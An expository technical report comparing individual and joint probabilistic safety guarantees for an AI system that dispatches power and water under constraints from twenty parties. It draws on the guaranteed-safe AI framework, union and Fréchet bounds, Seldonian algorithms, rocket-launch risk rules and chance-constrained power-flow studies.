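# Joint and individual probabilistic safety guarantees when many parties set constraints

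## What it means to guarantee safety to one party and to all of them

A probabilistic safety guarantee is an upper bound on the chance that a system breaks a rule someone has set for it. Engineers already compute such bounds for airbags, pacemakers and railway equipment. When an AI system runs shared infrastructure, many people and organisations (the parties) each set a rule for it (a constraint). An individual guarantee bounds, for each party separately, the probability that the system breaks that party's constraint. A joint guarantee bounds the probability that the system breaks at least one party's constraint. If every party has the same individual bound, the probability of breaking at least one constraint can be up to twice that bound with two parties and up to twenty times with twenty.

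### The guaranteed-safe framework

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of the environment and of how the AI system's actions change it. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is an algorithm that takes the system and the world model and produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification.

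The verifier examines the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. In the paper's formal definition, a policy takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action, so its choices may be random. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. If the number falls in a range fixed beforehand, the system qualifies.

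The guarantee, like every bound discussed below, holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. At level 9, the verifier delivers a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure under the world model is no higher than the reported one. They therefore also require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the pessimistic side where feasible.

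The definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them. The modeller can use a distribution when there is evidence for weighing rival models. If nobody can justify probabilities for the alternatives, as often happens with human behaviour, a set is more suitable. The modeller then lists the ways people might plausibly act, and the verifier has to check the specification under every one.

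The definition allows the same latitude for specifications. Twenty parties with one constraint each naturally supply twenty specifications. A verifier could report a probability for each, or merge them into a single specification ("all of these hold") and report one probability. Both fit the definition, but they are different guarantees. The difference matters for a use the paper recommends. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that parties who barely trust one another could coordinate through certificates, because each could audit the specification and check the proof. Each party would also need to know which of the two guarantees the certificate gives.

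*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants, states that the methods of the time could not give strong quantitative assurances about how the largest general-purpose models behave. Such assurances are more likely to be feasible for narrower systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme built on the framework. Its first plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), looked for applications where the science is settled and the difficulty is mostly the number of interacting parts, such as real-time power dispatch. By May 2026, the plan's second version, by Ammann, had made cybersecurity the first focus, but energy dispatch and water operations remained candidate applications.

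### A district with twenty parties

So take an invented but not outlandish case. An AI system dispatches electricity and water for a district. Every five minutes it decides which generators and batteries feed the grid, which pumps run and how much water leaves the reservoir. Twenty parties have set constraints on it (m = 20), among them these:

- The hospital requires that its grid supply never stay below 2 megawatts for more than ten minutes.
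- The river authority requires a flow of at least 3 cubic metres per second below the reservoir at all times.
- The factory requires that the voltage at its connection stay within 5% of the nominal value.

These constraints are operating margins. A breach at the hospital starts its own generators rather than causing deaths. The constraints also conflict, because water released for the river in the morning cannot drive a turbine for the hospital in the evening.

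A run is one pass of the policy through the world model from a fixed start to a fixed end. For the district, let a run be one day, which makes 288 decisions. Write V_i for the event that the run breaks party i's constraint at least once. The individual violation probability of party i is

p_i = P(V_i),

and an individual guarantee is the claim that p_i ≤ ε_i. The joint violation probability is the probability that at least one of these events happens,

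p = P(V_1 ∪ V_2 ∪ … ∪ V_m),

and a joint guarantee is the claim that p ≤ ε. The district's operator wants ε = 1%. Put the other way round, on at least 99% of days all twenty constraints should hold from midnight to midnight. If the world model is a set, each probability means the largest value that any model in the set yields.

Under these definitions, a day on which twelve constraints fail counts the same toward the joint probability as a day on which one fails. A five-minute dip in the river also counts the same as a riverbed that stays dry from dawn to dusk, unless the river authority writes a second constraint for the worse case. A bound is meaningful only if it states the length of the run. One percent per day allows an average of three to four days with a failure each year, so one percent per year is a far stricter bound.

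V_i also does not depend on whose fault the breach is. If a drought would have emptied the river whatever the dispatcher did, the day still counts as a breach. The two ARIA plans, by Dalrymple and Ammann, give examples of a different specification, which bounds the probability of harm relative to a baseline in which the AI does nothing. That specification is fairer to the AI system, but this report uses the version without a baseline, which is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often its generators will start.

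### Where the probabilities come from

To give P a definite meaning, the modeller must describe how one moment leads to the next. The simplest such description is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and a probability for each move from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state. A state of the district would record the reservoir level, the battery charge, the demand, the weather, and which lines and pumps are out of order. A run is a path through these states.

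A Markov decision process adds decisions to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a children's board game to explain how a Markov decision process relates to a Markov chain. Players throw a die to pick fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. Four faces of the die each stand for one kind of fruit, a fifth moves the raven, and the sixth shows a basket, which lets the player take any fruit. Only the basket involves a decision. The raven's chance of winning depends on how players use it, so until that is settled, the chance has only a minimum and a maximum. A fixed policy, such as "take from the fullest tree", leaves one action in every state. The decision process then becomes a Markov chain, and the raven's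 chance has a single value that a program can compute. The full game has around 22,500 states, and a toy version with two kinds of fruit has 90.

The dispatcher's problem has the same structure but is larger. Weather, breakdowns and demand correspond to the die, and the settings of generators, pumps and gates correspond to the basket. Once the dispatcher fixes the policy, every p_i and the joint p have definite values, whether or not anyone can compute them in practice.

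A policy with a memory complicates this slightly. If the dispatcher avoids cutting the factory's power twice in one day, it must remember whether it has already done so, and the current state of the grid no longer determines its next action. The probabilities are still well defined because, as *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) sets out, such a policy yields a Markov chain. The states of that chain are entire histories, though, and there are vastly more histories than grid states. In this small case, it is enough to add a yes-or-no entry to the grid state that records whether the factory's power has been cut that day.

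Probabilistic model checking is an established method for computing such numbers. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to algorithms from the 1980s. One of their sample properties is that the probability of a server taking over a second to respond is at most 0.02, which has the form p_i ≤ ε_i. Their survey includes an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with more than ten billion states, so a system's size alone does not rule out checking it.

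### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A certificate for the district might contain this sentence:

> Under world model W, a day of operation with policy π breaks at least one of the 20 constraints with probability at most 1% (ε). The procedure that derived this bound from simulated days yields a false bound with probability at most 0.1% (β). The auditors put the probability that W is wrong at 2% (δ).

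All three are small percentages attached to something going wrong, and people mix them up constantly. They have different causes and different remedies.

ε concerns days. Storms come, pumps fail, demand jumps, and on some days the policy cannot keep everyone within their margins. A flawless verifier working with a flawless model would still find this probability above zero. To lower it, someone has to change the policy, build spare capacity or persuade a party to accept a looser constraint.

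β concerns the luck of the verifier. If the verifier solves the chain's equations exactly, β is zero, leaving aside numerical rounding. Often the chain is too large for that, and the verifier simulates many runs and counts. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this statistical model checking. By bad luck the sample may contain too few bad days, and the bound that comes out of it is then false.

An example from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how large β can be when nobody calculates it. A self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and someone concludes that it "probably" fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails exactly once per million miles on average will complete a million clean miles about 37% of the time (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). So β for that conclusion is 37%, which few people would accept in a certificate. Three million clean miles would lower β to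 5%, but collecting more samples doesn't make the car safer. β also doesn't measure how far the true violation probability exceeds the bound when the bound is false. The true probability might be 1.1% or 30%.

δ concerns the world model itself. The same paper supplies the illustration: human drivers may get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them, and then the clean miles no longer describe the road. No quantity of further data from the old road would reveal this. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, has a similar case in a warehouse. A delivery robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the forklifts that use it never appeared in the training data. A verifier could calculate the collision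 probability in that model to ten decimal places, with β at zero, and the robot would still hit a forklift.

A model can predict well on average and still be unsafe, because the rare shortcut hardly affects the average. Yu (2026) makes the general point in *Towards Safe World Models* that safety does not follow from predictive accuracy, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can each lead to unsafe decisions. Writing the model as an exactly checked program helps with errors in dynamics. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes programs that reproduce the declared dynamics without error, though the declaration and perception can still be wrong. The dispatcher, for example, could have a river gauge that reads high or plans that omit a pipe.

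δ is also the softest of the three numbers. The verifier can compute ε and β. It cannot compute δ from inside W, so δ rests on audits, on monitoring after deployment and on judgement, although modellers can shrink it by giving ranges in place of exact probabilities. Delgrange proposes certificates that report the quality of the world model alongside the satisfaction of the specification, which seems the right instinct: a certificate with ε alone invites the reader to take δ for zero. Readers who go back to the 2024 framework paper should watch the notation, because there ε stands for the probability, per time step, that the world model is wrong.

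### Twenty true guarantees

This example ignores β and δ and assumes that the model is right and the verifier has solved it exactly. Each of the twenty parties holds its own certificate with ε_i = 1%, and each bound is tight, so every party's violation probability is exactly 1%. Over 1,000 days, each party, including the hospital, the river authority and the factory, can expect ten bad days.

The ten days may be the same for everyone, as when a heatwave drains the reservoir and overloads the main line, so that all the constraints fail together. The district then has ten bad days in 1,000, the joint violation probability is 1%, and the operator has met the target. But if the hospital's trouble comes from one cable and the factory's from one transformer, each party's ten days may be different from everyone else's. At least one constraint then fails on 200 days in 1,000, so the joint violation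 probability is 20%, the highest possible when twenty parties each have a violation probability of 1%.

The twenty certificates are identical and true in both cases, so the hospital gets what the operator promised it either way. But if the operator has also promised that on 99% of days nobody's constraint will fail, it keeps that promise in only one case. In the other, some constraint fails on twenty times as many days as the promise allows. What can we conclude about all the parties at once from a guarantee to each, and what else would we have to know to conclude more?

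## Choosing which promise to make

Before anyone tries to turn twenty individual bounds into a joint one, the operator should ask whether the parties need a joint bound. There are at least five promises to choose from. Let N be the number of constraints that a run breaks. In the district, N ranges from 0 to 20.

| Promise | In symbols | What party i can infer about its own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | p_i ≤ ε_i for every i | at most ε_i |
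| Joint | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ ε | at most ε |
| Both together | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ ε, and p_i ≤ ε_i for every i | at most the smaller of ε and ε_i |
| Expected number | E[N] ≤ c | at most c |
| Many at once | P(N > k) ≤ η | nothing, if k is 1 or more |

A joint guarantee covers each party because every day on which the hospital's constraint fails is also a day on which some constraint fails. So p_i ≤ p ≤ ε for all twenty parties, however their failures are related. But the joint guarantee doesn't specify how the risk is divided among them. With ε = 1%, the river authority's constraint could fail on ten days in 1,000 while the other nineteen parties' constraints never fail. That outcome is quite likely if the dispatcher minimises cost, because it will use the permitted risk wherever a breach saves the most money.

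Individual guarantees have the opposite weakness. They limit each party's risk, but the chance that at least one party's constraint fails may still be far higher than the risk to any single party, as with the twenty certificates.

An operator can promise both. An individual cap matters only if it is below ε, and the joint bound matters only if it is below the sum of the caps. Suppose the district keeps its joint target of 1% and caps every party at 0.2%. The caps add up to 4%, so the joint target still matters. If the policy uses the full 1%, at least five parties must share that risk.

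Different parties may also need their constraints met with different probabilities. In *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015) make the same distinction between individual guarantees, which they call conjunctive, and joint ones. In one of their examples, a download service promises its free users at least 0.8 megabits per second on 60% of connections, and its premium users at least 5 megabits per second on 95%. A single joint percentage cannot express both promises. The two kinds of guarantee are equivalent only when the permitted risk is zero, because if no constraint ever fails, both hold.

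### Counting violations

The expected number of violations has a convenient property: it is the sum of the individual probabilities, whatever the dependence between them. To see why, let I_i equal 1 if the run breaks party i's constraint and 0 if it does not. Then N = I_1 + … + I_m, the average value of I_i is p_i, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[N] = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m.

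A ledger makes this concrete. Give each of 1,000 days a row and each party a column, and put a tick wherever a constraint fails. Adding the ticks row by row gives the number of violations per day, and adding them column by column gives the number per party. The total is the same, and moving ticks up or down within a column doesn't change it. (If the world model is a set, adding up each party's worst case may overstate the total, since no single model need be the worst for everyone.)

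The same property makes the expected number blind to how violations cluster. The two cases of the twenty certificates, and a third in which only the river is in trouble, show what each measure picks up:

| What happens in 1,000 days | Highest p_i | Joint p | E[N] | P(N > 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves break all 20 constraints on the same 10 days | 1% | 1% | 0.2 | 1% |
| Each constraint fails on 10 days of its own | 1% | 20% | 0.2 | 0% |
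| Only the river's constraint fails, on 10 days | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0% |

The district with heatwaves looks better than the one with scattered failures on the joint measure, but worse in the last column. A district with three mobile generators and three water tankers can cope with 200 days of single breaches more easily than with ten days on which everything fails. The joint figure is also the same for the heatwaves and the lone dry river, although the heatwaves cause twenty times as many violations.

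A bound on the expected number of violations, E[N], implies a joint bound, because each day with any violation adds at least one to the count. An operator who kept E[N] at or below 0.01 would meet the 1% joint target, but this limit can be stricter than necessary. The heatwave district meets the joint target with an expected number of 0.2.

A bound on P(N > k) helps whoever has to deal with the breaches, such as the repair service, but it doesn't protect any individual party. With k = 3, the dispatcher could break the hospital's constraint every day of the year and still satisfy the bound.

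### What existing rules promise

US law on commercial rocket launches limits the risk both to the public as a whole and to each person. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the online text of section 450.101 in title 14 of the federal regulations, allows an operator to start a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 1 × 10⁻⁴ and each member's probability of becoming a casualty is at most 1 × 10⁻⁶. People who work on neighbouring operations have looser limits, 2 × 10⁻⁴ as a group and 1 × 10⁻⁵ each, and aircraft have a separate criterion. The same figures apply to re-entries. For an orbital launch, the limits cover the flight from liftoff to orbital insertion, so the rule also sets the period over which risk is counted.

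The collective criterion limits the expected number of casualties. This implies that the chance of any casualty is at most one in 10,000. The criterion also weighs an accident with fifty casualties fifty times as heavily as an accident with one, whereas a joint probability would weigh them equally.

The number of people exposed determines which limit is stricter. If 100 people each face the full one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of casualties is 10⁻⁴, which equals the collective limit. With fewer people exposed, the individual limit is stricter. With 100,000 people exposed, the collective limit requires the average risk per person to be a thousand times lower than the individual limit allows.

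Still, an expected count of 10⁻⁴ could mean one casualty in 10,000 launches or a hundred casualties in one launch out of a million. The regulation therefore adds a criterion for disasters. An operator can meet it by being ready to abort the flight, by demonstrating enough reliability, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause at most 1 × 10⁻³ expected casualties. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paper presented this conditional measure as a way to decide whether a rocket needs a flight safety system and when it must abort. In the district, a bound on P(N > k) would guard against the same kind of event.

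A collective limit also becomes stricter whenever a regulator counts more under it. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* put debris, toxic release and blast under one limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴. The agency later began to count ships outside the launch and landing areas as well. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee objected in its *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026) that the agency had added these ships without changing the thresholds, which are more than 15 years old. Some launches that the old rules allowed might therefore fail the new ones. The objection matters more now that all US launch licensing falls under these rules (FAA, 2026).

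The district's operator would face the same complaint after admitting a twenty-first party under an unchanged joint target, because the newcomer would use up part of the allowed risk that the other twenty had been sharing. Individual guarantees don't draw on a shared risk allowance, although a new constraint may still make existing guarantees harder to keep.

### One probability per constraint in machine learning

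In machine learning, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, chose individual guarantees. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, and published the framework in *Science* in 2019. The user defines each kind of bad behaviour by a function g_i, which is positive when a solution misbehaves, and picks a tolerance δ_i for it. (This δ_i has nothing to do with the δ that stands for a wrong world model.) An algorithm a, given random data D, must then satisfy

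Pr(g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_i for every i.

The words "for every i" stand outside the probability, so each constraint gets its own guarantee. A user who wants a joint guarantee can combine the constraints into a single function that equals 0 when they all hold and 1 otherwise.

The two readings are easy to confuse. In a tutorial on the framework, the University of Massachusetts describes this formula as a high probability that the solution breaks none of the constraints. That is a joint guarantee, which the formula doesn't provide. With twenty constraints and δ_i = 5%, the algorithm could satisfy all twenty inequalities and still return a solution that breaks a constraint every time, if each constraint were broken on a different twentieth of the possible data sets.

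The district's parties could also mistake δ_i for a limit on how often a constraint is violated. The probability in the formula is over which data happen to be collected, so δ_i is more like β, the chance that a verification misleads, than like ε_i. Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new rule for insulin doses must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than the old rule did. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a rule that broke this constraint, and three to six months of data were enough for it to find improvements. A tolerance of 5% here would have meant at most a 5% chance of getting a worse dosing rule, not that dangerously low blood sugar would occur on at most 5% of days. The hospital could get both kinds of assurance by defining g_i as its violation probability minus ε_i. Then ε_i would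 limit the probability of a violation, and δ_i would limit the chance that the algorithm returns a policy that exceeds ε_i.

In another experiment, on predicting students' grades, Thomas and colleagues needed a joint promise themselves. They wanted the average errors for men and women to differ by no more than a set amount in either direction, which required two constraints. They required each constraint to hold with probability 1 − δ/2 so that both would hold with probability 1 − δ.

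According to UMass' *AI Safety*, a Seldonian algorithm returns "No Solution Found" when the user's demands contradict each other or there is too little data for the requested certainty. With twenty conflicting constraints, that result would be common, and more useful than a policy whose bounds had been loosened without telling the user. The framework has a practical limit for an operator who buys a finished dispatcher, though. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can provide guarantees for the solution it returns but cannot regulate one trained by another algorithm.

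Statisticians have drawn the same distinction since the 1950s. A researcher who tests twenty hypotheses risks a false positive in each. The per-comparison error rate is that risk for a single test, and the family-wise error rate, a concept that John Tukey developed in 1953, is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole family of tests. The first corresponds to an individual guarantee and the second to a joint one. (Corrections for testing many constraints on one sample are a matter for the checking stage.)

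A joint guarantee need not cover all twenty parties. Just as statisticians decide which tests form a family, it is worth deciding which parties to cover jointly. The operator could promise that on 99.9% of days no constraint set by the hospital, the fire service or the waterworks will fail, and give each of the other parties an individual bound.

### The argument among power engineers

Power engineers have had this argument in a setting similar to the district's. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that respect every limit on lines, voltages and generators. Wind and solar power make the flows uncertain, so many researchers replace the fixed limits with chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a given probability. They can write a separate chance constraint for each limit or one joint constraint for all of them.

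Lubin, Dvorkin and Roald (2018) chose separate constraints in *Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow* for three reasons. Separate constraints limit the risk to each component, so they show which lines or areas are in danger. Earlier studies had found that separate constraints also kept the joint violation probability low, because few limits were active. Joint constraints were "notoriously difficult to enforce", since the available methods were either too cautious or too slow.

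The first reason is sound, but it is more about what to report than what to constrain. Whichever promise the operator has made, a verifier with the model and the policy can compute and publish all twenty p_i and the joint p. With a purely joint constraint, the operator gives up control over where the risk goes. *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* (Peña-Ordieres, Molzahn and colleagues, 2019) favours the joint form but concedes that separate constraints make it easier to allocate risk to components. Roald co-wrote both papers, so they hardly represent opposing camps.

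The second reason is that on most power grids only a few lines run close to their limits. If only three of the twenty constraints can fail, individual bounds of 1% keep the probability of any failure to at most 3%. More of the district's constraints may be at risk, because its parties wrote them expecting to lose something without them, and several parties compete for the same water. The operator would have to check how many of the twenty could ever fail before relying on this argument.

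The objection that joint guarantees are hard to compute has weakened the most. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues offered an algorithm that works from samples, suits large networks and avoids much of the caution of earlier methods. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (Brock, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reformulated the joint constraint exactly, where earlier methods had approximated it, for a whole set of probability distributions around the observed data. The method was tested on standard networks of 14 and 300 nodes. Separate constraints are also not always easier. For guarantees about long-run averages in Markov decision processes, the running time of the algorithm by Chatterjee and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of objectives when each has its own required probability, but only polynomially when they share a joint one.

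The argument for joint constraints is that they cover the security of the whole system. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues argue that separate constraints give no strong assurance that the entire grid is within its limits, and tightening them until they do can make the grid needlessly expensive to run.

One reply is that a joint bound at the same percentage is a stricter demand, and someone has to pay for it. How much depends on whether the constraints fail together. Brock and colleagues reason that if the uncertainties behind the constraints are highly correlated, satisfying all the constraints jointly costs only slightly more than satisfying one. The joint guarantee would then add little cost in the heatwave district. It would add much more in the district with scattered failures, but that is also where it changes the most.

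Another reply is that the whole system may not need protecting as a unit. A power grid usually does, because an overloaded line can trip and push its load onto neighbouring lines. A low river does not cause a failure at the factory in that way, but a joint bound treats both cases alike.

### Four questions for the operator

1. Is one violation a disaster for everyone? If it is, the operator should make a joint promise that covers every constraint with that effect. If the disaster comes only when many constraints fail together, a bound on P(N > k) fits better, with k set to the number of breaches the district can handle.
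2. Can money make good the harm? If so, a bound on the expected number may be enough. The operator can even weight each violation by the compensation w_i it would owe, and the expected bill is w_1p_1 + … + w_mp_m whatever the dependence. A party whose loss money cannot repair needs its own cap.
3. Do the parties tolerate different risks? Then they need individual bounds, alone or under a joint one, as the download service did.
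4. Must each party be able to check its own share? An individual guarantee makes this possible. The hospital can recompute p_i from the policy, the world model and its own constraint, and later compare the result with its log of generator starts. To recompute a joint bound it would need all twenty constraints, and some parties may prefer to keep theirs private.

Suppose that any breach in the district forces engineers to run the whole network by hand until midnight, which disrupts all twenty parties. That disruption justifies the joint target of 1%. The hospital tolerates less risk than the others and asks for a cap of 0.1%. The river authority gets a cap of 0.5% because it doesn't want the whole 1% allowance to fall on it, and it can check the result with its own gauge. The factory accepts payment for each breach, so it needs no cap beyond the 1% that the joint promise already gives it.

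## Deriving a joint bound from individual ones as parties multiply

The district's operator wants a joint bound of 1%, but a verifier often checks the constraints one at a time and produces twenty separate violation probabilities. Their sum is always a valid joint bound, however the violations are related, but it can be far higher than the actual probability that at least one constraint is violated.

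### The union bound

This result is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. With N again the number of constraints that a run breaks, the proof takes two lines:

1. Let I equal 1 if a run breaks at least one constraint and 0 if it breaks none. Then I ≤ N in every run.
2. Averages preserve the inequality, so p = E[I] ≤ E[N] = p_1 + … + p_m.

The bound overestimates the probability of a day with any breach because the sum counts a day with three breaches three times. If no day has more than one breach, the sum is exact.

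A verifier that knows only upper bounds ε_1, …, ε_m on the individual violation probabilities can add them to bound the joint violation probability p, so p ≤ ε_1 + … + ε_m. Twenty certificates at 1% therefore guarantee a joint violation probability of at most 20%.

The individual bounds can be added only if all the certificates cover the same policy, world model and length of run. If the operator retrains the dispatcher after the hospital receives its certificate but before the factory does, the two figures describe different policies, and their sum is not a valid joint bound for either. If the hospital's 1% covers a day and the factory's 1% covers any single hour, the factory's figure must first be converted to a daily one. Applying the same inequality to 24 hours instead of 20 parties gives a daily bound of 24%.

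### The range that individual probabilities leave open

The joint probability is also at least as large as the largest p_i, since it counts every party's breaches. Together with the union bound, and the fact that no probability exceeds 1, this gives the limits named after Maurice Fréchet:

max(p_1, …, p_m) ≤ p ≤ min(1, p_1 + … + p_m).

A wheel whose rim has length 1 can show which values are possible for p, the probability that at least one constraint fails. Each party gets an arc of length p_i on the rim, and its constraint fails whenever the wheel stops with the pointer in its arc. If all the arcs start at the same point, the longest one contains the others, and p equals the largest p_i. If the arcs lie end to end, p equals the sum of the p_i, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1. Other arrangements give every value in between. The individual probabilities alone can't narrow this range, because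 they give the lengths of the arcs but not their positions.

A policy that many people would call the fairest way to share a shortage can reach the upper end. Suppose the district is short of power every day, by an amount that cutting off one party would cover, and the dispatcher draws lots among the twenty to choose which one. Each party's constraint fails on 5% of days, so all twenty individual 5% guarantees hold, but the joint violation probability is 100% because one party is cut off every day.

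A dispatcher that minimises cost can produce the same result without a lottery. If cutting the factory's supply has already covered today's shortage, cutting the hospital's as well saves nothing, so it is cheaper to keep the hospital's permitted breach for another day. Individual limits give the dispatcher a reason to spread breaches over as many days as possible, which raises the joint probability of a breach.

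The lower limit holds for the true probabilities p_i but not for the certified bounds ε_i. Twenty certificates at 1% establish only that p is between 0 and 20%, so they don't show that anything will ever fail.

### How the joint risk grows

Between the two ends lies independence, where a breach at one party makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that nothing fails is then the product of the separate probabilities of success. With the same individual risk ε_i for everyone, the joint risk is 1 − (1 − ε_i)^m. For ε_i = 1%:

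| Parties (m) | All fail on the same days | Independent | Never two on the same day, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

Suppose each of 100 parties has a 99% guarantee that its own constraint will hold on a given day. The union bound on the probability that at least one constraint fails is then 100%, which is uninformative. Even if failures are independent, at least one constraint fails on nearly two days out of three.

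Assuming independence can also understate the joint risk. Cutting the factory's supply frees power for the hospital, so a breach at one party can make a breach at another less likely. When breaches coincide less often, the same individual risks produce a higher chance of at least one breach. The error is minor for small risks, at most 1.8 percentage points with twenty parties at 1% each, but serious for larger ones. In the lottery, where each party's risk is 5%, a verifier that assumed independence would report a joint risk of 64% when the true figure is 100%.

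### Working back from a joint target

An operator usually starts from the joint target and needs to know how strict the individual limits must be. The union bound gives a simple recipe: divide ε by m. For a 1% target and twenty parties, each party may have a violation probability of 0.05%, or one day in 2,000. (The shares need not be equal, as long as they add up to 1%.)

If the operator could prove that the violations were independent, each share would rise to

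1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/20) ≈ 0.0502%,

or one day in about 1,990. That is hardly worth a proof. Independence helps only through days with two or more breaches, which the union bound counts more than once, and such days are extremely rare when each breach is rare. There are 190 pairs of parties, and the chance that a given pair fails on the same day is 0.0005², so all the pairs together account for about 0.005%. As a rule of thumb, independence lowers the union bound by a fraction equal to half the sum of the risks. If the sum is 20%, the bound comes down by about a tenth. If the sum is 1%, it comes down by half a percent of itself.

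Individual limits can be much looser when failures overlap. If all twenty constraints fail only on the same days, each party can have the whole 1%, which is twenty times its share under the union bound. If the parties fall into four groups of five, and the members of each group always fail together, each party can have 0.25%. An operator who wants looser individual limits should therefore look for constraints that fail together, because evidence that they are unrelated barely loosens them.

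### What a stricter share costs

A share of 0.05% is twenty times stricter than 1% but need not cost twenty times as much. The dispatcher meets a constraint by keeping a safety margin between the planned value and the limit. The cost depends on how fast that margin grows as the share shrinks, which depends on what the modeller assumes about the errors.

Roald and Andersson (2017), in *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, use a margin based on the normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the error in a quantity has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the planned value must stay at least

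Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_i) · σ

away from the limit. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. A modeller who knows only the mean and the variance can use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's. Hou and Roald (2020), in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow*, take it as the safe starting point of a search for smaller margins. It replaces Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_i) with √((1 − ε_i)/ε_i). Both margins, in standard deviations, for a joint target of 1%:

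| Parties sharing the 1% | Share of each | Gaussian margin | Margin from mean and variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 44.7 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 |

Under the Gaussian assumption, the margin grows by 41% as the number of parties rises from one to 20, and by only another 13% as it rises from 20 to 100. If only the mean and variance are known, the margin grows roughly with the square root of the number of parties.

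The river authority requires 3 cubic metres per second. Suppose the day's lowest flow differs from the plan by a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 cubic metres per second. The dispatcher must then plan for 3.23 cubic metres per second to keep the risk at 1%, and for 3.33 to keep it at 0.05%. The stricter share requires about 8,300 more cubic metres of water a day. If the dispatcher knows only the error's mean and variance, the same change in risk raises the planned flow from 4.0 to 7.5 cubic metres per second. That requires about 300,000 more cubic metres a day, which may be more than the reservoir holds.

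The second margin is so large because it protects against rare but severe shortfalls. In the worst distribution for it, the flow is almost exactly as planned on 1,999 days and falls short by about 4.5 cubic metres per second on the 2,000th. A release gate that occasionally jams shut would produce roughly this pattern. Under the Gaussian formula, such an event is practically impossible, so the small margin is safe only if the world model includes jammed gates separately.

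The Gaussian formula is also least reliable at the small violation probabilities that stricter shares require. Roald and Andersson tested it on a standard 24-node network with 17 uncertain loads, using 5,000 samples from historical records of the Austrian grid, which don't follow a normal distribution. When they permitted a violation probability of 10%, the constraint that failed most often did so in 9.3% of samples. When they permitted 1%, the worst constraint failed in 1.4% of samples, and in 2.0% after they made the load fluctuations a quarter larger. The formula was thus slightly too cautious at 10%, but at 1% it allowed up to twice the permitted rate of violations. Part of the error comes from a linear approximation of the power flows, since samples from a true normal distribution still gave 1.3% and 1.7%. At a permitted 0.05%, 5,000 samples would contain two or three breaches of a given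 constraint, too few to tell whether the formula holds.

### What power-flow studies measured

The same experiment shows how far the joint violation rate can stay below the union bound. Roald and Andersson set individual constraints on each generator's active and reactive power, the voltage at every node and the current in every line. They counted the samples in which at least one constraint failed. They raised the allowed violation probability for each voltage and current constraint from 1% to 5% and 10%, and kept it at 1% for the generator constraints. With an upper and a lower limit at each of the 24 nodes, the voltages alone account for 48 constraints.

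| Permitted for each voltage and current | Worst single constraint | At least one constraint | Union bound from the 48 voltage limits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 48% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 14.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 23.3% | 100% |

Each sample is one set of load errors at one moment, so 7.4% is the estimated chance of a breach at that moment. The chance of at least one breach over a day of changing loads would be higher.

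Few limits are active, which is the main reason for the gap and the one Lubin and colleagues gave. A constraint with plenty of room has a violation probability near zero, whatever its certificate permits. In this network, none of the voltage limits that could vary with the loads was binding, so those 48 constraints contributed almost nothing. Still, at least six constraints must have contributed to the 7.4%, because five failing at the worst observed rate of 1.4% would give at most 7.0%.

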